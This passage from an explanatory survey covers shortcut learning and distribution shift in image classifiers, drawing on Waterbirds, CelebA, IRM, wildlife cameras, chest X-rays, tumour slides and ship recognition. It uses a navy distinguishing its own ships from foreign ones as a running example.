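A new last layer can only use features the network has already learned, so the network must have learned a good deal about the birds but given that information too little weight. Another test supports this. On a version of Waterbirds that the researchers built, a network with standard training scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

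A later experiment qualifies the evidence for simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignored a car or truck when a handwritten digit in the same image also indicated the class. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated that experiment and varied how often the digit and the vehicle matched in the training images. When they always matched, the network misclassified every mismatched test image in the worst group, and a new last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle. A new last layer could recover it when 1% or 5% of the training images were mismatched. When the vehicle was replaced with something easier to learn, such as another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could recover that feature even without mismatched training images. A network's answers can therefore depend entirely on the simple feature while its internal features still contain information about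 the other one.

In the first version of the paper, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all examples of the rare groups before training the network, then fitted the last layer on balanced samples that included them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. A navy that has no photographs of its own ships abroad when it trains its network might therefore be able to correct it with a few dozen taken later. The method makes unseen combinations easier to correct, but it still needs some examples of them.

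Part of the method's success on Waterbirds comes from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet. Without it, the method did far worse on Waterbirds, though it still did well on the much larger CelebA. Features learned from ImageNet alone were not good enough either.

The experiments also suggest that rare photographs may be more useful for fitting the last layer if the network has not already trained on them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.0% when the researchers fitted the last layer to rare examples they had held back, and 80.7% when the network had already trained on those examples. The likely reason is memorisation, since the features of a memorised picture differ from those of a new one. On Waterbirds, holding the examples back made no real difference.

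Some of the reliance on the wrong features is in layers before the last. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, a standard ImageNet network predicted the shape's class in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Guessing the groups

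Labelling the context of every training picture is expensive, and a developer may not know which contexts matter. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, JTT, that guesses which examples are rare. It trains a network briefly in the standard way and collects the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network with those examples repeated many times in the data. The idea is that a briefly trained network relies mostly on the context, so its mistakes should come largely from the rare groups.

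This worked quite well on Waterbirds. Pictures of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the mistakes, and 87.5% of them were misclassified. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified picture with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit came from repeating the right groups rather than from the particular pictures chosen.

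JTT does not use group labels in training, but someone must choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples that network gets wrong. A comparison table in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when these settings are chosen using validation data with group labels, and 40.6% when the validation data have no group labels.

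Liu and colleagues obtained both CelebA figures with the same training procedure. They got 81.1% by choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and 40.6% by choosing those with the highest average accuracy. On Waterbirds the corresponding figures were 86.7% and 62.5%. Choosing by average accuracy tended to favour a weaker penalty and longer training, which let a network memorise its rare examples. The 2026 table also gives an average accuracy of 88.0% beside both CelebA results. In the original paper that average belongs to the version tuned for the worst group, so it should not appear beside the 40.6%.

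The other remedies depend on validation in the same way. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them first by worst-group validation accuracy, then by average accuracy. All figures below are worst-group test accuracies, and the last two columns are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a dataset of online comments.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Four datasets, chosen by worst group | Four datasets, chosen by average |
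|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Standard training scored 79.7% on CelebA here, against 41.1% for Sagawa and colleagues at the usual settings and 47.2% for Liu and colleagues. JTT had no clear advantage over standard training on either image dataset. A developer who searched the settings thoroughly and had group labels in the validation data could get much of the benefit of these remedies without changing the training objective. Results from different papers are therefore poor evidence that one method is better than another, unless equal effort went into choosing the settings.

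Choosing settings takes few labels. On Waterbirds, JTT did as well with 119 labelled validation pictures as with all 1,199, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with about 60. About 13 of the 119 would show waterbirds on land. That is enough to separate settings that differ by 20 or 40 points, but too few to certify a classifier, as the calculation for ten photographs of own ships abroad showed.

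None of this works for an unseen combination, because the training data contain no pictures of it for the first network to get wrong, and the validation data contain none for choosing the settings.

### Looking for links that do not change

Group DRO and balancing require a label for each example's context, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only a label for its source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with cows. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Most developers pool and shuffle the pictures before setting aside a held-out split, which destroys the evidence of this difference.

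IRM looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every source, or "environment", $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with numbers instead of pictures. A quantity $x_1$ helps to determine $y$, and $y$ in turn determines $x_2$, with some noise at each step. If the noise in $y$ has variance 10, the best prediction of $y$ gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.09 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.91. If the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A prediction from $x_1$ alone has the same best weight, 1, in both environments, so IRM would keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$, even though $x_2$ predicts better in both. Training for the worst environment would not find this solution,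 because it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favours $x_2$.

The exact problem is very hard to solve for a deep network, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the network's output would reduce the loss in some environment. The guarantees are also limited, because the main theorem applies to linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains.

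For the navy, the environments might be different years or different fleets. IRM could use the fact that own ships were abroad more often in some years than in others. If they were never abroad in any year, a classifier that answers "own" only for an own hull in home waters would make no mistakes in any environment. It would satisfy IRM's condition, because the same rule would be best in every environment, but it would still misclassify own ships abroad once deployed.

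*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with standard training. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. In each run, the researchers trained a network on all the domains but one and tested it on the remaining one. They searched over settings in the same way for every method and trained 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative 67.2%. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

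This is strong evidence against the claims made for many methods, but weaker evidence about reliance on context. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven collections the domain changes how the images look and probably has little connection with the label. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and standard training 52.0% when the settings were chosen by training-domain validation. When the settings were chosen on data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. IRM could thus exploit the change in the link, but only if the developer already had examples from the place where the classifier would be used. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives a plausible reason, which is that validation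 data from the training domains contain the same spurious correlation and so favour the wrong settings.

Newer results for IRM are mixed. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, ran IRM on datasets in which the context does change, and chose settings using both average and worst-group validation accuracy. On their version of Waterbirds, IRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 23.7% for standard training, though the standard training result varied by about 21 points between runs. On the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, where the test pairs dogs with backgrounds they never had in training, IRM reached 35.2% and standard training 54.9%.

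Medina and colleagues' method did better on those unseen pairings, scoring 66.3%. It trains one network to identify the dog and another to identify the background, and penalises the first for relying on the same parts of the picture as the second. It needs a context label for every training picture but no examples of the missing pairings, so it is one of the few remedies here with direct evidence on unseen combinations. That evidence is weak, because the result varied by almost 9 points between runs and the dogs were computer-generated. The method also assumes that object and context occupy different parts of the image, which is reasonable for a ship and a coastline but not for haze or a camera's colour cast.

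IRM can also work with guessed environments, which remove the need for group labels in the training data. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training data in half by how much more closely each example resembles its own class than the other class, and apply IRM to the two halves. They still need group labels in the validation data, which they use to retrain the last layer. They choose between versions of the network only after this retraining, because a version that does badly beforehand may have the better features. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

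### Modelling the whole picture

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can predict the label from the waters. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, so it must also account for the hull. To classify a picture $x$, it picks the label $y$ with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and which many image generators also use. The researchers added noise to the test picture, had the model remove it given each possible label in turn, and chose the label that gave the smallest error.

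These experiments used no group labels, even to choose settings, and trained every network from scratch. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for standard training. Standard training scored much higher in most of the other papers, probably in part because their networks were pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA the generative classifier scored 69.4% and standard training 50.5%, but balancing the two hair colours alone gave 68.9%. JTT scored 42.1% under these conditions, close to the 40.6% that Liu and colleagues reported without group labels in validation.

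The Waterbirds result supports the view that ordinary training neglects the core feature because using the context already removes most of the loss. Li and colleagues also tested a new context, tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and the generative classifier scored 90.8% against 78.3%. They did not test unseen combinations of familiar objects and contexts. For a generative model of own ships trained only on images from home waters, foreign scenery would presumably still be evidence against "own". It is hard to predict whether the hull would outweigh the scenery.

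### Making or collecting the missing pictures

The most direct remedy is to add more examples of the rare groups. In SAGE, Luo and colleagues do this without group labels. They sort each class into clusters of similar pictures, adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures for each cluster, and generate more for the small clusters until the training set has doubled in size. They also generate a balanced set for retraining the classifier's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA.

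These are strong results for a method that uses no group labels in training or validation. But the clusters only approximate groups, and a small cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a rare context. SAGE also looks for clusters within each class, so if the archive had no images of the navy's own ships abroad, SAGE would have no cluster of them to enlarge. A developer who knew what was missing could prompt an image generator for it specifically, but would then depend on how accurately the generator drew the navy's own hulls.

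Taking real photographs avoids that problem but costs more, so it helps to know which ones to take. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, treat each picture as two noisy measurements, one of the core feature and one of the context. For any mix of groups, they calculate the best linear classifier and its accuracy in each group. They then use the derivative of the mean group accuracy to find which change in the mix would help most.

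In one calculation the balanced mix gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes tried gave at least 91.8%. Some of these mixes do well because location gives no information about whose ship it is. If 80% of own ships and 80% of foreign ships were in home waters, for example, the four groups would be far from equal, but in this model the best classifier would ignore the waters and do as well as with equal groups. The navy should therefore care more about breaking the link between ship and place than about equal numbers, and the easiest way to break it might be to photograph foreign ships visiting its own ports.

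The calculation assumes the classifier that is best for the whole training distribution, so it leaves out memorisation. It treats a group of ten photographs the same as a group of one thousand if each makes up the same share of its archive, although a real network could memorise the ten. In experiments on images and text, however, Pan and colleagues found that several unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one, and that from some starting points, changing the mix in their proposed direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance.

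## Studies of classifiers on ships, wildlife and patients in new places

In most experiments so far, researchers built the shortcut into the data or chose data in which they already knew of one. Evidence from ordinary datasets comes from single cases, in which someone works out what a classifier relies on, and from field studies, which compare accuracy in familiar and new places. The most famous single case, a story about tanks, probably never happened.

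### The tanks and the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. On new photographs taken by the Pentagon, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-out photographs had the same flaw, as in the navy's archive.

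The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source. The earliest published accounts date from the early 1990s, and they contradict each other on almost every detail. In some, the photos of tanks show sunshine and the photos of forest show cloud. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky told a version in which the photos differed because two rolls of film had been developed differently.

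The tank story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, at which he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone checked. Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose project reports describe a processing step that removes overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to make the results secret, and that secrecy would have made the rumour hard to rebut.

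Branwen accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but argues that the tank story exaggerates it. Developers usually pretrain modern networks on a large, varied dataset and routinely vary the brightness of training images at random. When a classifier is tested on another dataset, its accuracy tends to fall but not collapse. In one older comparison, a car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on cars from another dataset.

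These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would fail completely because of brightness alone, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would partly fail on rare groups. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds were also pretrained on general photographs, and they still misclassified 40% of the images in their worst group.

### A boat classifier that relied on water

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patches of texture in each region of a picture and multiplies the summaries by learned weights. The Fisher vector classifier, but not the neural network, relied on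 water to recognise boats.

To find this out, the researchers traced each answer back to the pixels with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for a label such as "boat" and passes that score backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

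$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. Pixels with positive relevance counted towards "boat" and those with negative relevance counted against it. The researchers display these relevances as a heatmap over the photograph.

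The older classifier's heatmaps showed that, for almost every boat picture, most of the evidence came from water at the bottom. Sails that stuck up in front of the horizon counted against "boat", apparently because they interrupted the view. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The neural network relied mainly on the boat's outline, and the shape of the wreck counted as evidence for "boat".

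The ordinary test scores showed little sign of the problem. The older classifier had an average precision of 70.9% for boats, well above its average of 60.0% over all 20 categories. The network had 77.2% for boats. For horses, the older classifier had 80.5% and the network 81.6%, although the older classifier relied heavily on a copyright tag in a lower corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. An audit of the collection before training might have found the tag, which had gone unnoticed for years.

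A heatmap shows how the method divides up a score, but not necessarily what would change the classifier's answer, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph when they removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they added the tag to the car's picture. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

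However, this network also relied on a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the developers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge. This usually added a strip of plain blue to pictures of aeroplanes, and the network partly relied on that strip to recognise the aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps one by one, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

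This comparison does not show that neural networks in general avoid relying on context. The two classifiers differed in training data as well as design, since the network had trained first on ImageNet and then on a later, larger version of PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the variety of ImageNet as one reason for the difference in results.

Well-documented cases can also become distorted in retelling. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite, as a similar case, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. But Branwen points out that the researchers had trained that classifier badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the problem. A case like the boats does show that a classifier can learn the surroundings from images that nobody rigged. Developers can't use such cases to estimate how often this happens, because people publish the striking examples and not the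 many classifiers in which they found nothing odd.

### Wildlife cameras in the American Southwest

Field studies come closer to measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses. Some of the best data come from ecologists, who leave motion-triggered cameras in one spot for months, so the background barely changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the scene. Ecologists also badly want classifiers that work at new sites, because a project can produce millions of pictures. Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports one ecologist's estimate that a team usually takes six or seven months to sort them.

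Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyote, bobcat and bird. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken on even days at ten of the cameras. They then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at those ten cameras, and on pictures from nine other cameras. They used pictures from the remaining camera for validation.

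The researchers ran the comparison on whole pictures and again on pictures cropped to a hand-drawn box around each animal. The cameras take short bursts of pictures, so the researchers also scored each burst, counting it as correct if the network got at least one frame right.

| Error rate | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% |
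| Cropped animals, best frame of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% |

Cropping the pictures lowered error at both familiar and new cameras, probably in part because the network no longer had to find a small animal in a large scene. The gap in error between familiar and new cameras fell from 22 percentage points to 11, but it grew slightly in relative terms. Error at new cameras was 2.2 times as high as at familiar ones for whole pictures and 2.4 times as high for cropped ones.

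The background is probably not the whole problem, because cropping would then have helped more. A cropped image still includes some ground and vegetation, but cropping also can't remove other differences between cameras. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash. The angle and distance to the animal can also differ, as can the kinds of bush or rock that hide part of it. The background may have had little to do with one mistake at a new camera, where the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

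Beery and colleagues also trained networks to locate animals without naming them, and these did much better at new cameras than the classifiers did. On single frames, one network's mean average precision fell from 77.1% at familiar cameras to 70.2% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident detection in each burst, it fell only from 84.8% to 84.1%. So networks could still find an animal against new scenery, but had more trouble identifying it.

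Part of the gap may arise because the familiar cameras were unusually easy. An animal that lived near a camera could appear on both even and odd days, so the test pictures may include individuals from the training set. Each camera also had its own mix of species, so the scenery there was a useful clue. A network that used this clue would lose that advantage at a new camera, even if the new scenery did not mislead it. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain the gap.

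The study alternated the days because dividing the pictures at a single date made the test harder. The vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons, so even pictures from a fixed camera can show a distribution shift.

More pictures from the same cameras helped only a little. In separate runs on cropped pictures of animals, accuracy at new cameras rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures to 83.4% with all of them. Using ten cameras instead of two also made little difference. This seems to conflict with Hidayat's results for more varied backgrounds, but Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten cameras.

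They also estimated that a class needed about 500 training examples to reach a certain error rate at familiar cameras and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. This twentyfold difference is rough because it comes from fitted straight lines that explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes.

### From Africa to America

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, tested a much larger change of location. They trained models on about 231,000 cropped pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania and tested them on Beery and colleagues' American pictures. Most of the models were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures with captions. CLIP can label an animal by comparing its picture with a written description of each species, so it can name species that were missing from the African data.

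One model was CLIP with an adapter, a small component that the researchers added and trained on the African pictures while leaving the rest of CLIP unchanged. It scored 84.8% on held-out African pictures. The American pictures all came from cameras that were new to this model. It scored 27.5% on pictures from the cameras that Beery and colleagues had used for training, and 16.2% on pictures from the cameras they had kept for testing.

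Much of the fall from 84.8% to 16.2% may be unrelated to scenery. The American test includes species that don't live in the Serengeti, and the two sets have different numbers of classes. A fairer comparison is with the same kind of model before any training on African pictures, because the test pictures and the list of species are then the same.

| Model | First group of American cameras | Second group of American cameras |
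|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no African training | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with adapter, African training | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| Long-CLIP, no African training | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| WildIng, African training | 50.1% | 40.0% |

Training CLIP on African wildlife made it worse at recognising American wildlife, by about 12 points on one group of cameras and 18 on the other. Likewise, if a navy adapted a general model to its own archive, the adapted model would score much better on the archive but might do worse abroad than the original.

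WildIng, the researchers' own method, avoids this loss. It builds on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, and adds a second model that describes each animal in words before classification. The researchers reasoned that a description of a coyote's coat and ears should stay much the same from one region to another. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the species descriptions. WildIng scored 50.1% on the first group of cameras with descriptions from ChatGPT, but below 30% with descriptions from three other language models.

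Santamaria and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to Beery and colleagues' original, training and testing on the American pictures alone. Their best model had an error rate of 8.3% at familiar cameras and 15.5% at new ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% for the 2018 network on cropped animals. The stronger model seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it, although the two sets of pictures are not identical because the later researchers used an automatic detector to crop and filter theirs.

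A large and varied training set does not guarantee success at new sites either. In a short *PLOS Biology* article, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) describe a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from 18 American camera studies. It was about 97% accurate on pictures from those studies but as little as 36% on other datasets from the same region. They conclude that most or all current measures of how well a model will transfer are severely misleading, except in very restricted settings.

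The example does not fully support that conclusion. The 36% is the lowest of the results on other datasets, so it shows how badly a classifier can do on new data rather than how it typically does. Even if every model loses accuracy at new sites, the models with the best held-out scores might still do best there. Researchers have examined this by testing many models on the same camera-trap and X-ray data.

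Choosing training pictures more carefully can help. Owen Okuley, Christina Aiello and colleagues at Oregon State University studied how to select them for a model that recognises bighorn sheep. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species in trail camera photos* (2025) reports that their approach improved accuracy at both new and familiar sites. The navy would want both, since a fix that improves accuracy abroad but reduces it at home is harder to justify.

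### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The classic study in medicine is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018). They collected about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

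Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the NIH. On the combined data, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.86. A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time. The hospital was therefore a context feature, much like the navy's home waters, that a network could use to predict pneumonia without learning anything about lungs.

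A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals and 0.82 in Indiana. This fall could have many causes, so Zech and colleagues selected training sets that differed only in the rate of pneumonia at each hospital. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. This experiment on field data is much better evidence of a shortcut than the fall from 0.93 to 0.82.

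The networks are old, so we can't tell from the result how a current X-ray model would perform. But any developer who pools records from a hospital with many sick patients and one with few still creates the same kind of link between hospital and disease.

### Tumour slides and hidden companions

A more recent study found shortcuts in the patient's own tissue. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined models that predict molecular features of a tumour from a microscope image. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

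One of the molecular features is a mutation in the BRAF gene. Tumours with this mutation often have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict the BRAF mutation by recognising signs of MSI. To see how well this could work, suppose 1,000 patients are divided as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
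|---|---|---|
| **MSI** | 120 | 80 |
| **No MSI** | 40 | 760 |

A model that predicts a BRAF mutation whenever it detects MSI is right about 880 of the 1,000 patients and has an AUC of 0.83. But among the patients with MSI, its AUC is only 0.5 because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Its AUC is also 0.5 among the patients without MSI, where it misses all 40 mutations. The overall AUC of 0.83 therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two groups.

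Dawood and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real models, and accuracy fell substantially when they assessed the models only among MSI-positive tumours or only among high-grade breast cancers. They also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%.

Any predictor that uses the link between a mutation and the features that usually accompany it should do somewhat worse within subgroups. A good doctor who used every available clue would also do worse among patients who all shared the most informative one. But the comparison does show that the overall score greatly overstates how well the models detect the particular mutation. This matters most for patients who have only one of two features that usually occur together, such as those with a BRAF mutation but no MSI.

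This study found the problem without data from a new hospital. Testing the model at one might not have exposed it, because a model that uses MSI as a shortcut for predicting BRAF mutations will be just as accurate there if the two are correlated in the same way.

The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a model by Campanella and colleagues that predicts mutations in the EGFR gene from lung cancer slides. They developed it with 8,461 slides from an international collection. Its mean AUC was 0.847 on internal data and 0.870 at outside centres, and it reached 0.890 in a trial in which the model ran alongside normal care without influencing it. This is good evidence that accuracy need not fall when a model moves to a new hospital. Comparisons within subgroups would be needed to find out whether the model detects EGFR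 mutations themselves or something that usually accompanies them.

### Ships

Few studies have measured how well ship classifiers perform in new places. A direct test of the navy's problem would mean training a classifier on ships photographed in some waters and testing it on the same classes of ship in others. This would be hard to carry out because navies rarely publish such photographs.

 

Most research on ships is about finding them rather than telling whose they are. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, reviewed 76 papers on ship detection and related work. The papers relied mainly on satellite radar, and nearly all the methods drew a box around a whole ship. Beery and colleagues' results suggest that detection and identification can transfer very differently to new places.

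Gupta and colleagues also tested how a change in the images affected a standard detector. They trained it on a public dataset of Chinese origin, which contains 608 images of American and allied warships with boxes around the radars and missile launchers. The detector's mean average precision was 0.926 on the dataset's own test images, but 0.411 on computer-generated images of an American destroyer in the open ocean.

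The detector found only a quarter of the parts in the generated images, but 85% of its detections were correct. It scored 0.51 on views from oblique angles and 0.18 on views from nearly overhead. The training images included overhead views from satellites, but these were low-quality screenshots.

This is a large drop for a model trained on warships, but it is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar waters, because open ocean is an ordinary setting for a destroyer. The test replaced real photographs with generated ones and also changed the mix of viewpoints, and either change could account for the result. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model would have limited use for targeting in the real world. They may well be right, but a test on generated images is indirect evidence.

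In *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification*, Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) used real photographs taken at sea that included few examples of some types of object and some kinds of weather. They generated a balanced set of images and adapted a classifier from those to the real photographs. Accuracy improved most for the rare objects and the rare weather, which fits the view that classifiers are weak in conditions with few examples.

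*HullProbe* (2026) examines which parts of a ship a classifier relies on by swapping parts between photographs of different ships. On SeaShips, a collection with six types of vessel, a classifier with 98.4% accuracy had a hull share of 0.31, which the researchers regard as substantial. Swapping a single part changed the answer in 25% of cases. The sample was only 48 ships, and the researchers call the numbers indicative. They had also cropped the pictures to the vessels and trained a new classifier for this collection. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can rely substantially on the hull, but not whether it would still do so against another coast.

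The reason to expect a classifier to fail on a navy's own ships abroad therefore comes mostly from studies of birds, wild animals and patients. The direct evidence on ships and their surroundings consists of the boat classifier that relied on water and Kattakinda and Feizi's photographs of ships on grass, neither of which involves telling one navy's ships from another's.

### What changes along with the place

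Many things change at once in a new place. In pathology, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences in staining, scanner optics, magnification, image compression, tissue section thickness and patients. Labels can change too. One hospital may determine MSI by staining for certain proteins and another by testing the DNA, and the two methods sometimes give different results for the same tumour. A model that learned one hospital's labels would then appear to make mistakes at the other, even if it had recognised what it was trained to recognise.

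| Comparison | Roughly constant | Changed together |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues: old to new cameras | Region, species, labelling | Scenery, lighting, type of camera, individual animals |
| Santamaria and colleagues: Africa to America | Cropping to the animal | Species, scenery, cameras, climate |
| Zech and colleagues: X-rays across hospitals | Disease to detect | Patients, rate of disease, equipment, labelling |
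| Gupta and colleagues: photographs to generated images | Parts to detect | Realism, viewpoint, image quality |

A fall in accuracy in any of these comparisons matters to anyone who plans to use the model in the new place, but it does not identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the scenery caused the fall, the navy needs photographs of its ships against other coasts. If the camera caused it, the navy could photograph ships at home with the cameras it uses abroad. If the two archives follow different labelling rules, new photographs won't help until someone reconciles the rules.

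Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time within field data. Cropping images tests how much the wider scene contributes, and equalising disease rates tests the link between hospital and diagnosis. When a foreign warship visits the navy's main base, only the ship changes, while the pier, the camera and the people who label the pictures stay the same. If the classifier labels the visitor "own", a new camera or labelling rule cannot be the reason.

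## Comparisons of accuracy across thousands of models

A navy choosing among fifty classifiers may mainly need to know which will be most accurate abroad, rather than exactly how accurate each will be. If the classifier with the highest score on a held-out split is usually also the best one in new waters, ordinary validation is useful even though its scores are too high. The imaginary water and hull classifiers show that this ranking can be wrong, but researchers have also checked it across thousands of real models.

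### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that validation is informative comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple ones that copy the label of the most similar training picture to modern neural networks. They plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on a held-out split (in-distribution) on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a test set from a different distribution (out-of-distribution) on the vertical axis. In most comparisons the dots lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

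The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Second test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New pictures collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
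| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
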